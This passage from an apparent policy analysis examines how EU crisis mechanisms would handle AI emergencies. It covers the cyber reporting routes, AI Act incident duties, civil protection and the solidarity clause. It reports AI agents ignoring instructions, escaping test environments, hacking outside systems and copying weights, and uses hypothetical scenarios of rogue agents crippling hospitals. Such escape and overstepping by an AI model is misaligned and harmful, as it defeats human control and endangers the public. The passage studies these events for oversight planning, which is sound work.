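The Presidency needs little evidence to activate the IPCR, but someone has to provide it. An official warning about an AI emergency could come through national cybersecurity teams or through the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable AI models, but both routes work best after damage has occurred.

### The cyber route

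The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), usually called the Cyber Blueprint, sets out the first route. It is a recommendation, so governments are not legally required to follow it, but it builds on binding rules, mainly NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on the cybersecurity of critical sectors.

Suppose the AI agent in scenario A gets into a Belgian hospital's network. Under NIS2, the hospital must send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. In most countries, this warning goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). The team helps the hospital contain the agent and can share technical details through the CSIRTs network, which links the teams of all 27 member states and the EU institutions. If Dutch and French analysts recognise the same traces, the network advises a second body, EU-CyCLONe,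 that a large-scale incident may be under way.

EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, consists of the officials who manage cyber crises for national governments. Its chair comes from the country that holds the Council Presidency, which gives the Presidency an early view of a crisis. The officials assess the consequences, propose ways to limit them and brief the Council. Once the Presidency activates the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), it should consider inviting EU-CyCLONe to roundtables, and the two networks' reports can feed into the Integrated Situational Awareness and Analysis (ISAA) reports.

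An incident is large-scale if it causes more disruption than one member state can handle or significantly affects at least two. Hospital failures in four countries would qualify.

Much of this is voluntary. The Blueprint only encourages governments to share news of a significant incident, and each network decides whether to activate. The networks have until June 2027 to agree on a common severity scale. Until they do, an incident that Estonia rates as critical might count as moderate in Portugal. The scale is to cover effects such as interrupted services, the number of organisations hit, and financial or political damage, so a dangerous model that had not yet caused any harm would score close to zero.

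The Blueprint also barely covers AI developers. Its annex lists the existing EU crisis mechanisms for each critical sector. Health has about a dozen and electricity has a coordination group, but digital infrastructure, which includes data centres, has none. AI development is not a listed sector, and the AI Office does not appear among the relevant actors. The AI Office could still be involved indirectly through the Commission, which attends EU-CyCLONe as an observer and becomes a full member when a large incident threatens essential services.

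Still, the cyber networks can discuss an AI risk before it causes damage. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafted its advice on frontier AI on 4 May, shared it with both networks on 8 May, and took their comments until mid-June (ENISA, 2026). They were discussing how new models in general might affect cybersecurity, which is easier than discussing a named company's training run.

### The reserve of responders

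The Cyber Solidarity Act, a 2025 regulation, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security firms that can assist with serious incidents. National cyber crisis authorities, computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, may request their help. Some non-EU countries that take part in the EU's digital funding programme may also apply. A hospital has to apply through its national authorities.

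Under the Blueprint, the firms should start work within 24 hours of a request. Governments also inform both cyber networks of their requests, which helps spread the warning. In scenario A, responders could remove the agent from hospital systems and help restore patient records, but they would have no authority over the company that built it. In scenario B, there would be nothing to clean up, but governments may use the unused services to prepare, such as by scanning hospital systems for weaknesses that the new model might exploit.

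### What AI developers must report

The second route starts with the developer. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Models with systemic risk are roughly the most capable on the market, and the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty also applies to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, so it covers the developer in scenario C.

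The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code gives four, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
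|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. A company must also report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused the incident. The first report must describe the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and any action it recommends to authorities. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

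A company that has not signed the code still has to report under the Act, but it can argue about what "undue delay" means. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

The Act and the code also differ on what counts as a serious incident. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines one by its results: death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds cybersecurity breaches, which matters a great deal for escaped AI agents because a model can break into another company's servers without killing anyone or destroying anything. Neither text requires companies to report near misses. The code mentions them only as background data to include in a report on a serious incident.

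### How reporting worked in 2026

In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. OpenAI filed no formal report on another case, the RubyGems incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv. The AI Office still knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

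The two best-known cases came in the summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies made both public, but the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of an October Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the breaches had hit any organisations based in the EU. A minister deciding whether a crisis exists would want that answer on the first day. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which could open that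 month or in January.

The companies may not have been legally required to report these events. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both escapes happened during tests. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The code covers more, since its signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law, and a company facing a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales would have good reason to argue this in court.

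American developers may tell the US government about an AI emergency first. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models at both companies had helped find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. No system had been attacked, so the discovery would probably not have counted as a serious incident in Europe, even though it affects the security of every European government. EU ministers might learn of a similar discovery only when the US government or the company decides to share it.

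### From the AI Office to ministers

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 has no rule requiring the AI Office to pass the reports it receives on to the ERCC or the Presidency. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. It expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers and gave it sole responsibility for many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The AI Office will therefore receive more information, but the amendments do not appear to have added a link to the crisis arrangements.

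The AI Office can still pass on a warning. It is part of the Commission, whose internal alert system for major crises, ARGUS, lets officials share news of "foreseeable or imminent" threats across departments before any damage occurs. The Commission can then request a monitoring page, or it can help start information sharing. Officials must decide whether to take each of these steps, probably with incomplete test results and under pressure from a company's lawyers. The Commission's planned crisis coordination hub might speed up its internal steps.

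Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but it does not affect their rights to exchange information and issue warnings. An AI Office lawyer could therefore approve a short alert to other departments that leaves out the technical details.

The Act provides for one type of warning before harm occurs. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office, and under Article 90 it can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. To do so, the panel needs to obtain evidence of the risk. Before the Commission uses its investigative powers in response to an alert, it must inform the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. This is the closest thing in AI law to a duty to warn governments of a danger in advance. However, the board's members mostly come from the ministries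 and regulators that apply the AI Act, and they may have little contact with the ambassadors and crisis officials who would run an IPCR response.

The news could come from a worried employee. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about that provider through a separate channel, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. They also warned that the AI Office was short of people and that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and they called for its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. An office in that position could take weeks to recognise a good tip.

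Checking a tip may also require access to the model. Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, in April 2026. It offered access to ENISA, which still had none, after meeting the Commission on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Before getting access, the EU had to set up security safeguards for using the model. A September Euronews headline read *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*. Access might come faster under a formal investigation, but this delay was as long as some training runs.

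### The July 2026 plan

The European Commission had a chance to connect AI warnings to crisis management in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026. The plan has nine key actions, including a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, faster repair of software flaws and training for security staff. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

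The plan's most relevant action is an EU capacity to evaluate AI models, due in 2027. Its evaluators would test models before release and produce "early warning signals when risks are identified". Most of the leading outside evaluators are based outside Europe, so this would partly reduce Europe's dependence on what developers choose to disclose. But the plan does not specify who would receive the signals or how quickly, and it does not mention the IPCR, EU-CyCLONe or the ERCC. The closest it comes to an escalation procedure is a suggestion that authorities share information on AI-driven threats through "relevant Union networks".

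The plan calls for contingency measures in one situation, when a provider or a foreign government cuts off Europe's access to a model with advanced cyber skills. A hospital that relies on such a model to find flaws in its software could reasonably worry about this. A halt order would also cut off the hospital's access, so the measures could be useful in scenario C, but they would not help anyone decide that a model needs to be stopped.

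### A dangerous training run with no damage yet

In scenario B, a company is three weeks into a six-week training run when its safety team finds that the model has broken out of its test environment and reached another part of the company's network. Engineers shut the model down within an hour, then resume training with tighter controls.

On the cyber route, this might count as an incident, since the model compromised a system it was not supposed to enter. But it affected one company in one country, and engineers fixed it within the hour. NIS2 may not cover the developer. If the company told the national CSIRT anyway, the CSIRT would not have to share the information. The Blueprint asks everyone to pass on signs of a potential large-scale incident, so a worried official would have grounds to raise the case with other countries, but a less worried one could just as easily conclude that the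 matter is closed.

The cyber route does not start if the only alarming evidence is a test score, because a model that tests as very good at designing attacks on power grids has not compromised anyone's data or services by doing so.

The AI Office may already know that the run exists. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and the provider may learn this before training ends. Companies that follow the code must also estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest level of risk that their existing models have reached, so the office may have that forecast too. But the detailed report on the model's actual risks is normally due only when the company puts the model on the market. Under the code, the report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an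 interim version.

The escape might not require a report. If the model had copied its weights to an outside server, a company following the code would have five days to report it. If the model stayed inside the company's network, the company could call the event a near miss, and if the danger has appeared only in a test score, no incident has occurred. In each case, the company could also argue that the research exemption applies. A cautious company might tell the AI Office anyway, and the code would not treat this as an admission of wrongdoing.

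The employee is the remaining source of a warning. If she uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool, the Commission learns of the problem and can question the company or pass on a warning through ARGUS. If she goes to a national regulator instead, as in the original version of the scenario, the regulator has no clear duty to tell Brussels, because nothing the law defines as serious has happened yet.

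A single government can bypass all of this by inviting the Presidency to activate the IPCR, which requires no formal incident report. If the host government does not want a meeting, its neighbours might, but they would first have to learn of the run, perhaps from their intelligence services or the press.

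## What can the EU's civil protection system send, and can it order anything?

The Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM) is the only one of the EU's three crisis arrangements that regularly delivers people and equipment. A government in trouble can ask for help without persuading the Presidency or waiting for ministers to meet, and other governments decide whether to provide it. The officials who run the system can arrange a great deal of aid, but they have little authority over governments and none over companies.

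### From request to delivery

*Decision No 1313/2013/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), since amended several times, sets the rules. Suppose the AI agent in scenario A has closed operating theatres and damaged part of the power grid in Slovenia. Slovenian authorities send a request to the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC), the Commission's round-the-clock crisis centre in Brussels. The request should be as specific as possible, such as one for forty generators of a certain output and two surgical teams.

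The ERCC forwards Slovenia's request for help to contact points in the other EU members and ten non-EU countries, including Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. Each government must promptly work out whether it can help and reply, but it may decline. Slovenia accepts the offers it wants, the ERCC helps with transport, and the EU generally pays at least 75% of the cost of moving or operating the aid. Slovenian authorities direct the teams once they arrive.

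A government can also request help when a disaster is imminent. Countries outside the system can request it too, as the United States did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

The 64 activations in 2025 were about three times the number in 2019, the last year before the pandemic. There were more than 100 in 2020, when nearly every country needed medical supplies or help bringing stranded citizens home.

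### Who controls the aid

| Source of help | Who holds it | Who decides whether to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous offers | National governments | The government making the offer |
| European Civil Protection Pool | Governments that register teams and equipment in advance | The government that registered them |
| rescEU, the EU-financed reserve | Mostly member states, on the EU's behalf | The Commission, through the ERCC |
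| Transitional rescEU, mainly firefighting aircraft | National governments, with EU money towards keeping them ready | The government that provides them |

Governments join the pool voluntarily. In return for EU money, they are expected to send a registered team when another country needs it. They can refuse because of an emergency at home or, in exceptional cases, for other "serious reasons". The team stays under national command, and its government can call it back.

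The Commission comes closest to having command over rescEU, a reserve that lawmakers created in 2019 after fire seasons in which several countries needed aircraft at the same time and had none to spare. The Commission decides where permanent rescEU equipment goes and chooses between competing requests, in close coordination with the country that asked and the country hosting the equipment. When wildfires worsened in Serbia in August 2026, the EU sent four rescEU helicopters stationed in Czechia, Romania and Slovakia, according to the European Commission's *EU sends urgent support to Serbia as wildfires intensify* (2026). Germany and Romania supplied firefighters on the ground.

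This authority to deploy equipment covers only the rescEU reserve. The Commission could direct a generator from the reserve to a hospital in Ljubljana, but it could not requisition one from a company or tell the Slovenian government which buildings to supply first.

### Italy's request for masks

In late February 2020, Italy asked for face masks and other protective equipment through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism. The Emergency Response Coordination Centre passed the request on, but on 10 March Maurizio Massari, then Italy's ambassador to the EU, wrote in Politico that no EU country had responded.

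The other governments had not broken the rules, which required them only to consider the request. Most expected to need their own masks within weeks. A system that moves spare equipment between countries works well for an earthquake, which leaves most of Europe untouched, but badly when every country expects the same disaster.

On 19 March, the Commission added medical supplies, including masks and ventilators, to rescEU. Romania and Germany were the first to host the stockpile, and the EU paid most of the cost. By early May, masks from the reserve had gone to Italy, Spain and Croatia. Governments also helped in other ways. In April, for example, Romania and Norway sent doctors and nurses to northern Italy through the UCPM.

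Wired-Gov's *Civil protection* reports that in late 2020 EU ambassadors backed rules that would let the Commission buy some rescEU equipment directly in urgent cases, with the EU budget covering the full cost. The rules became law in 2021. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)212* (2024) reports that, in an evaluation of the UCPM, a large majority of the stakeholders consulted considered the bigger medical stockpile a notable achievement. Many of them presumably work in the system, but their view is hard to dispute, because the Commission now has supplies it can send even if every government says no.

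Lawmakers responded to the failure by giving the Commission its own supplies, but no power over anyone else's. The first deliveries from the new stockpile came about two months after Italy's request, which was fast for a new EU programme.

An AI failure could make member states reluctant to share resources, as the pandemic did. A flood stays in one river basin, but hospitals all over Europe may run the same software. If an AI agent disabled that software in four countries, the other 23 could send help, but if the agent threatened all 27, each government would want to keep its technicians and generators at home.

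### Why the system cannot command

The 2013 Decision is based on Article 196 TFEU, under which the EU is to "encourage cooperation" between member states in preventing disasters and protecting people from them. Parliament and the Council may adopt measures to help with this, "excluding any harmonisation of the laws and regulations of the Member States". This is why civil protection counts only as a supporting competence.

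Governments must still answer requests for help, share summaries of their risk assessments and name contact points. These duties concern information and cooperation, and they apply only to governments, not to AI developers, cloud providers or electricity companies.

The Commission probably could not use Article 196 to order a data centre to shut down. Under Article 2(5) TFEU, EU action in a supporting field may not supersede the member states' own competence, and shutting down a data centre in Denmark is a decision that the treaty leaves to the Danish authorities. A lawyer could argue that such an order is not the harmonisation that Article 196 rules out, because it leaves all 27 sets of national rules unchanged, but this would probably not overcome the limit in Article 2(5).

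If a disaster is imminent and could affect other countries, the member state where it is likely to occur must notify them without delay. It must also notify the Commission if the effects could be significant. In scenario B, a government that knew of a dangerous training run might therefore have to warn its neighbours even if AI law did not require a report.

The host government could dispute this in two ways. It could argue that no disaster is imminent, which is easy to do when the model has not harmed anyone. It could also point out that the duty falls on the country where the disaster is likely to occur. If a dam is about to burst, that is usually the country with the dam, but a model trained in one country might do all its damage in others, and the text is unclear about who must then give the warning.

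### What it could send in an AI emergency

In scenario A, much of what the UCPM already has would be useful:

- Generators could keep hospitals and water pumps running. Governments and the Commission have sent thousands of them to Ukraine through the UCPM since 2022.
- Medical teams could bring field hospitals and treat patients whose own hospitals had closed. Other countries could also take patients in, as they did after a nightclub fire in North Macedonia in 2025.
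- Shelters would help if a long power cut left people without heating.
- Decontamination units would matter if the failure caused a chemical leak, for example by disabling the controls of an industrial plant.

Removing the agent from the hospitals' computers would be a job for the EU's separate cyber reserve.

In scenario B, the UCPM has almost nothing to send. None of the rescEU categories covers computing, and there is no team whose job is to inspect a training run or shut one down safely. The host government could ask for expert advisers, whom other governments would nominate. The advisers would come only if the host wanted them, and they could enter a data centre or read test results only if the host or the company let them.

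Neighbouring countries could still prepare for the damage. In recent summers, European countries have stationed firefighters in Greece and other hot countries before fires started. A government worried about an AI training run in a neighbouring country could likewise ask for generators or medical teams in advance. It would have to explain why, and other governments might first learn of the run from the request.

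In scenario C, the UCPM might be most useful after a halt order. If France cut off a foreign AI system that its hospitals used for scheduling and diagnosis, some could get into serious difficulty. The 2013 Decision defines a disaster by its actual or possible effects on people, the environment and property, so France could ask for help even if its own order caused the disruption. A minister might find it easier to sign such an order if other countries had already offered staff to help the hospitals.

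### AI as a tool and as a hazard

EU civil protection officials have so far treated AI mainly as a tool for responders. In 2025, the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published advice on AI in emergency and crisis management. It covered how AI could support people handling a crisis, for example by analysing large amounts of data quickly, but not crises caused by an AI system.

Some governments list AI as a risk. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register classes it as a "chronic" risk, which builds up over a long period, unlike sudden emergencies such as a flood or an attack. The European Commission's periodic overviews of disaster risk concentrate on established hazards such as floods, wildfires, industrial accidents and pandemics. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to JOIN(2025)130* (2025), which accompanied its preparedness strategy, the Commission admitted that the EU had no integrated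 assessment of risks, threats and their knock-on effects.

A government can ask for help with a hazard that is not on any official list. The lists matter earlier, when officials decide what to buy and whom to train, and few of them include an AI emergency. Officials can also fail to prepare for a hazard that is listed. In February 2020 the reserve held no masks, even though every serious list of risks included a pandemic.

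### The proposed crisis hub

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2013 Decision from January 2028. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (COM(2025) 548) would combine civil protection with funding for health emergencies and provide €10.7 billion over seven years. The proposal's articles do not mention AI, but they define a disaster as a situation that has or could have a severe impact "regardless of its origin", and they add critical infrastructure to the things a disaster might affect.

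The main new element is the planned Crisis Coordination Hub, which would deal with crises that affect several sectors at once, such as Scenario A, which involves hospitals and power grids. The Hub would monitor risks, brief governments regularly and keep contact points in each country. It could support the response when the Council asked it to, when governments were using the IPCR or the solidarity clause, or when a response had begun under another EU crisis law. In such cases the EU could pay up to 100% of the costs, and the Commission could buy equipment or give governments money to buy it.

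The Hub could also give AI incident reports a route from the AI Office to the EU's crisis managers, which the AI Act does not provide. Article 27 of the proposal would require the Hub to have a framework for receiving notifications about crises that reach the Commission under other EU laws. A report to the AI Office could qualify, but only if officials already regarded the incident as a crisis, so a worrying test score would probably not be passed on.

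The proposal contains no power to halt an activity, and governments would still decide whether to send their own teams. The Commission proposed that the Council decide when the stronger crisis arrangements start, citing the EU's "support competence" and national sensitivities about expanding its role in crises. The new law would place no duties on AI companies, although it would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state and can bind companies, as the AI Act does. The Commission chose that form partly so that unspent money could carry over from one year to the next.

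Negotiators also could not add a power to stop training runs without a different legal basis. The proposal relies on Article 196 and two other treaty articles, one on public health and one on the EU's financial rules. Article 196 and the public health article both rule out harmonising national laws.

### Where the negotiations stand

Governments wanted tight control over the Hub. The Council of the EU's *Presidency progress report on the proposal for a Regulation* (2026) describes their concerns as of June, after they had submitted more than 2,500 comments and drafting suggestions in six months. They worried that the Hub would duplicate existing bodies and collect too much sensitive data, and they wanted a say in its tasks. The Cypriot Presidency's drafts renamed it the "Cross-sectoral Crisis Support Hub", dropping the word "coordination". If the final law restricts the data the Hub may collect,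 the route for AI incident reports could also narrow.

The Presidency also wanted the UCPM to stay focused on "consequence management" (dealing with a disaster's effects) and to respect national responsibility for security and defence. This suits scenario A, but in scenario B a government hosting a training run could cite both principles to keep the Hub out.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 12 November by 424 votes to 105, with 83 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands €12.42b boost for disaster response and health crises* (2026). Its members asked for €12.4 billion, a firefighting fleet available from 2028, better early warning and a legal status for volunteers. The main demands reported from the vote do not include a power to give orders. Members also debated resilience to cyberattacks and other hybrid attacks at the same session, according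 to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

The governments followed on 20 November with a partial negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *MFF 2028-2034* (2026). Parliament and the governments can now negotiate a final text with the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues. BILL's *Union Civil Protection Mechanism and Union support for health emergency preparedness* (2026), an automated legislative tracker, already lists the file as being in trilogues. The amount of funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments are negotiating separately. The Presidency's provisional figure in June was €10.2 billion, about €2.2 billion less than Parliament wants.

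The negotiators could still make the system more useful for scenario B without giving it the power to issue orders. For example, rescEU could include a team of engineers who advise a government on a model's test results or on how to shut down a large computing cluster safely. This would fit within Article 196 as long as the team went only where a government had requested it.

The Commission can currently add a new category to rescEU with the approval of a committee of national representatives, which is how it added medical supplies so quickly in March 2020. The Council of the EU's *Second partial Presidency Compromise on Cluster 2 of UCPM-HER* (2026), a February draft, would have the Commission draw up a plan every five years and propose new types of equipment or team to the Council. If the final law keeps that change, ministers who doubted the danger from AI could block the engineering team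 before recruitment began.

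## Would an AI emergency count as a disaster under the solidarity clause?

An AI failure that had closed hospitals would almost certainly count as a disaster under the solidarity clause. A dangerous training run that had not yet hurt anyone might count too, but a government would struggle to meet the clause's other conditions. Lawyers have little to go on besides the legal texts, because no government had invoked the clause when Villani (2021) examined it in detail in *The Concept of Solidarity within EU Disaster Response Law*.

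### The four paragraphs of Article 222

Article 222(1) of the consolidated treaty text (European Union, 2020) applies when a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. The EU and its members must then act together, and the EU must mobilise all the instruments at its disposal, including any military resources that governments make available.

The second paragraph requires governments to assist the affected state if its political authorities ask, and to coordinate with each other in the Council. The third paragraph leaves it to the Council to decide how the EU carries out its own obligations under the clause, which the Council did in the 2014 Decision.

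Under the fourth paragraph, the European Council must regularly assess "the threats facing the Union". It can do this for any kind of danger, without anyone invoking the clause first. In the 2014 Decision, the Council of the European Union allowed the European Council to request reports on particular threats from the Commission, the High Representative and EU agencies. Costa could propose such a report on AI when national leaders return to the subject in February 2027. Unless the leaders decided otherwise, the report could draw only on assessments that EU bodies had already made and information that governments volunteered. The European Commission's *Joint Proposal for a Council Decision* (2012), written with the High Representative, provided for regular threat reports from 2015, but the Council of the European Union made them optional.

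### Prevention for terrorism, assistance for disasters

Article 222 gives the EU more to do about terrorism than about disasters:

| What the EU must do | Terrorism | Natural or man-made disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the threat | Yes | No |
| Protect democratic institutions and civilians | Yes | No |
| Assist a member state in its territory | Yes, if it asks | Yes, if it asks |

Suppose Austrian police learn that a group is planning to blow up a dam. Article 222 requires the EU to help prevent the attack, and the text does not make this depend on a request from Austria. If engineers instead warn that the dam is cracking from age, the article provides only for assistance in Austria, at Austria's request. An AI model that is dangerous because of careless engineering is more like the cracking dam.

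The history of the clause explains the difference. Myrdal and Rhinard (2010), in *The European Union's Solidarity Clause*, trace the clause to the convention that drafted a constitution for the EU in 2002 and 2003. Its working group on defence was thinking mainly about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The group's chair, Michel Barnier, also wanted the EU to have common disaster-response units, and proposed adding natural and man-made disasters to the clause. After the Madrid bombings of March 2004, national leaders adopted an early version, covering only terrorism, as a political declaration. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in 2005, but the Lisbon Treaty later included the full clause, which also covered disasters.

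The German foreign policy institute SWP (2010) called the solidarity clause a cross between a solidarity declaration, a commitment to disaster relief and a traditional collective defence mechanism. An accidental AI emergency would come under the disaster relief commitment.

The general promise to act "in a spirit of solidarity" is a weak basis for arguing that there is a duty to prevent disasters. The promise covers disasters as well as terrorism, but it applies only once a member state is a "victim".

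### What counts as a disaster

The treaty does not define its terms. The 2014 Decision has four definitions:

- A disaster is any situation that "has or may have a severe impact" on people, property or the environment.
- A terrorist attack is a terrorist offence as EU criminal law defines it.
- A crisis, much as in the IPCR's rules, is a disaster or terrorist attack that needs a timely response at EU political level.
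- A response is action taken in the event of a disaster or terrorist attack to address its "immediate adverse consequences".

The definition of a disaster does not depend on its cause. Martino (2016), in *The "Solidarity Clause" of the European Union*, finds the term "man-made disaster" so broad that it could cover a sudden mass arrival of migrants. Martino, an official in Austria's interior ministry, suspects that the Commission and the High Representative left the scope vague on purpose. Myrdal and Rhinard interviewed 57 EU and national officials, and few wanted to narrow the kinds of threat covered. Most thought the clause should serve as an umbrella for all EU cooperation on crises, including failures of critical infrastructure.

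A disaster caused by an autonomous AI agent would be "man-made" even though no person chose what the agent did, because people built the agent and released it. Even if it were not man-made, the phrase "any situation" would cover it.

The severity of the harm is a more serious obstacle. The Commission's draft required only an "adverse" impact, but the Council changed the word to "severe". The impact must also be on people, the environment or property. This easily covers closed hospitals and power cuts, but less clearly covers an AI system that floods an election campaign with convincing fake videos. The treaty mentions democratic institutions only in connection with terrorism, so a government would have to argue that the fake videos had a severe impact on people.

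### Invoking the clause before any harm

The words "may have" are the best argument for early invocation. Villani concludes from them that a government may invoke the clause over a potential disaster as well as an actual one. A change in the drafting also supports this reading. The Commission's draft would have let only the "victim" of a disaster invoke the clause, but the final text lets the "affected Member State" do so, and a country can be affected by a danger before it is hurt. It would also be absurd to make Luxembourg's government wait until people fell ill if a radioactive cloud were drifting towards the country.

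There are also good arguments against early invocation. The word "victim" is still in the treaty, and the Council cannot widen a treaty article by adopting a decision under it. The solidarity Decision's definition of "response" is another obstacle. The 2013 Decision on civil protection defines a disaster in nearly the same words, but its definition of "response" expressly includes action "in the event of an imminent disaster". The Council adopted the solidarity Decision only six months later and did not include those words. Villani notes that the Decision does not mention invoking the clause to prevent an event, and considers its scope in time unresolved.

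The drafting history gives opponents less support than it first appears to. The Commission's draft covered an "actual or imminent terrorist attack", and the Council deleted "imminent". Ministers may have wanted governments to wait until an attack had happened, or they may have thought the word unnecessary because a threat to commit a terrorist act is already a terrorist offence under EU law. The deletion also affected only the wording on attacks, since the draft never used "imminent" for disasters.

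A middle reading fits the texts better than either extreme. "May have" could refer to an event that has begun but whose effects are still unknown, such as a chemical leak before anyone has tested the water. On this reading, a government could invoke the clause once a rogue AI agent had spread into hospital software, even if every ward was still working. A training run that had stayed inside the developer's network would not qualify.

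Even on the broadest reading of the clause, invoking it early would probably not get a government help with stopping the danger. The government could get help preparing for the consequences, but it can already request that through the UCPM.

### Who can invoke the clause, and how

Under Article 4 of the 2014 Decision, only an affected member state can invoke the solidarity clause. It must first have used the "existing means and tools at national and Union level" and then consider that the crisis "clearly overwhelms" the response capabilities available to it. The Commission's draft did not include "clearly".

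The second condition makes the clause a last resort. A government whose hospitals had lost power would normally ask for generators through the UCPM before turning to the solidarity clause. Martino thinks the text probably requires the government to exhaust the other tools first, rather than letting it do both at once.

The final text of the solidarity clause lets the affected state judge whether invoking it is justified. During the negotiations, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Italy and Britain wanted the Council to have a say in that judgement, according to Villani. Some governments feared that countries would neglect their own preparations and rely on everyone else's. Martino points out that a government could invoke the clause without trying anything else first, and the other governments would have no procedure for rejecting the request. They could still complain, and a government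 that expected to need their goodwill again would have a reason to be careful.

The country's political authorities send the invocation to the Presidency of the Council and, through the ERCC, to the President of the Commission. The Commission had wanted to be the main recipient, with the Presidency only notified, but governments insisted on putting the Council in charge. Villani reads "political authorities" to mean the central government, which would mean Bavaria or Flanders could not invoke the clause on its own.

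Only the state that invoked the clause can end the invocation. It must tell the same recipients as soon as it considers the need has passed. An invocation has no time limit, and the Decision does not settle whether the clause suits a long-running crisis as well as a single event. This could matter if an AI agent kept reappearing for months despite repeated clean-ups.

### Scenario A: hospitals and power grids have failed

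The failures in scenario A have had a severe impact on people in several countries, so they would count as both a disaster and a crisis. The difficult condition is that they must "clearly overwhelm" a country. A large country that could restore its patient records from backups within two days would not qualify, but a small one that had also lost part of its power grid might. The Decision refers to a single affected state, so each of the four countries would probably have to invoke the clause separately.

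Governments would also want to stop the copies of the agent still running. This would probably count as a response, just as putting out a fire would. But the treaty provides for assistance to a state "in its territory". If Slovenia asked for help, technicians could come and remove the agent from Slovenian servers. If other copies were running on servers in Austria, Slovenia's request would not give anyone authority over those servers.

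The 2014 Decision also covers offshore infrastructure in a member state's territorial sea, in its exclusive economic zone or on its continental shelf. Its only examples are oil and gas installations, but a North Sea wind farm disabled by an AI agent would presumably qualify.

### Scenario B: the training run looks dangerous

A host government that wants to stop the run in scenario B already has authority over the data centre, so it can hardly claim that the situation clearly overwhelms it. It might lack a law that lets it order a halt, but foreign assistance cannot supply a missing law. It has a better case if the problem is technical, for example if it has no engineers who know how to shut the system down safely. Even then, it would first have to ask for advisers through the ordinary channels.

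A host government that does not want to stop the run will not invoke the clause, and no one else can invoke it on that government's behalf.

Neighbouring countries could try to invoke the clause for themselves. Suppose the data centre is in Finland and the Estonian government believes that the model could disable Estonia's power grid. A disaster may originate outside the country that asks for help, so Estonia could call itself an affected state if "may have" covers a danger at this stage. It would still have to argue that the danger clearly overwhelmed it, which is difficult while its grid is working normally. Any assistance would go to Estonia, and the clause would not entitle Estonian or EU officials to enter the Finnish data centre.

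Estonia might invoke the clause anyway to force a discussion. An invocation obliges the Presidency to activate the IPCR in full, even if other governments regard it as an abuse of the clause.

### Scenario C: the system runs outside the EU

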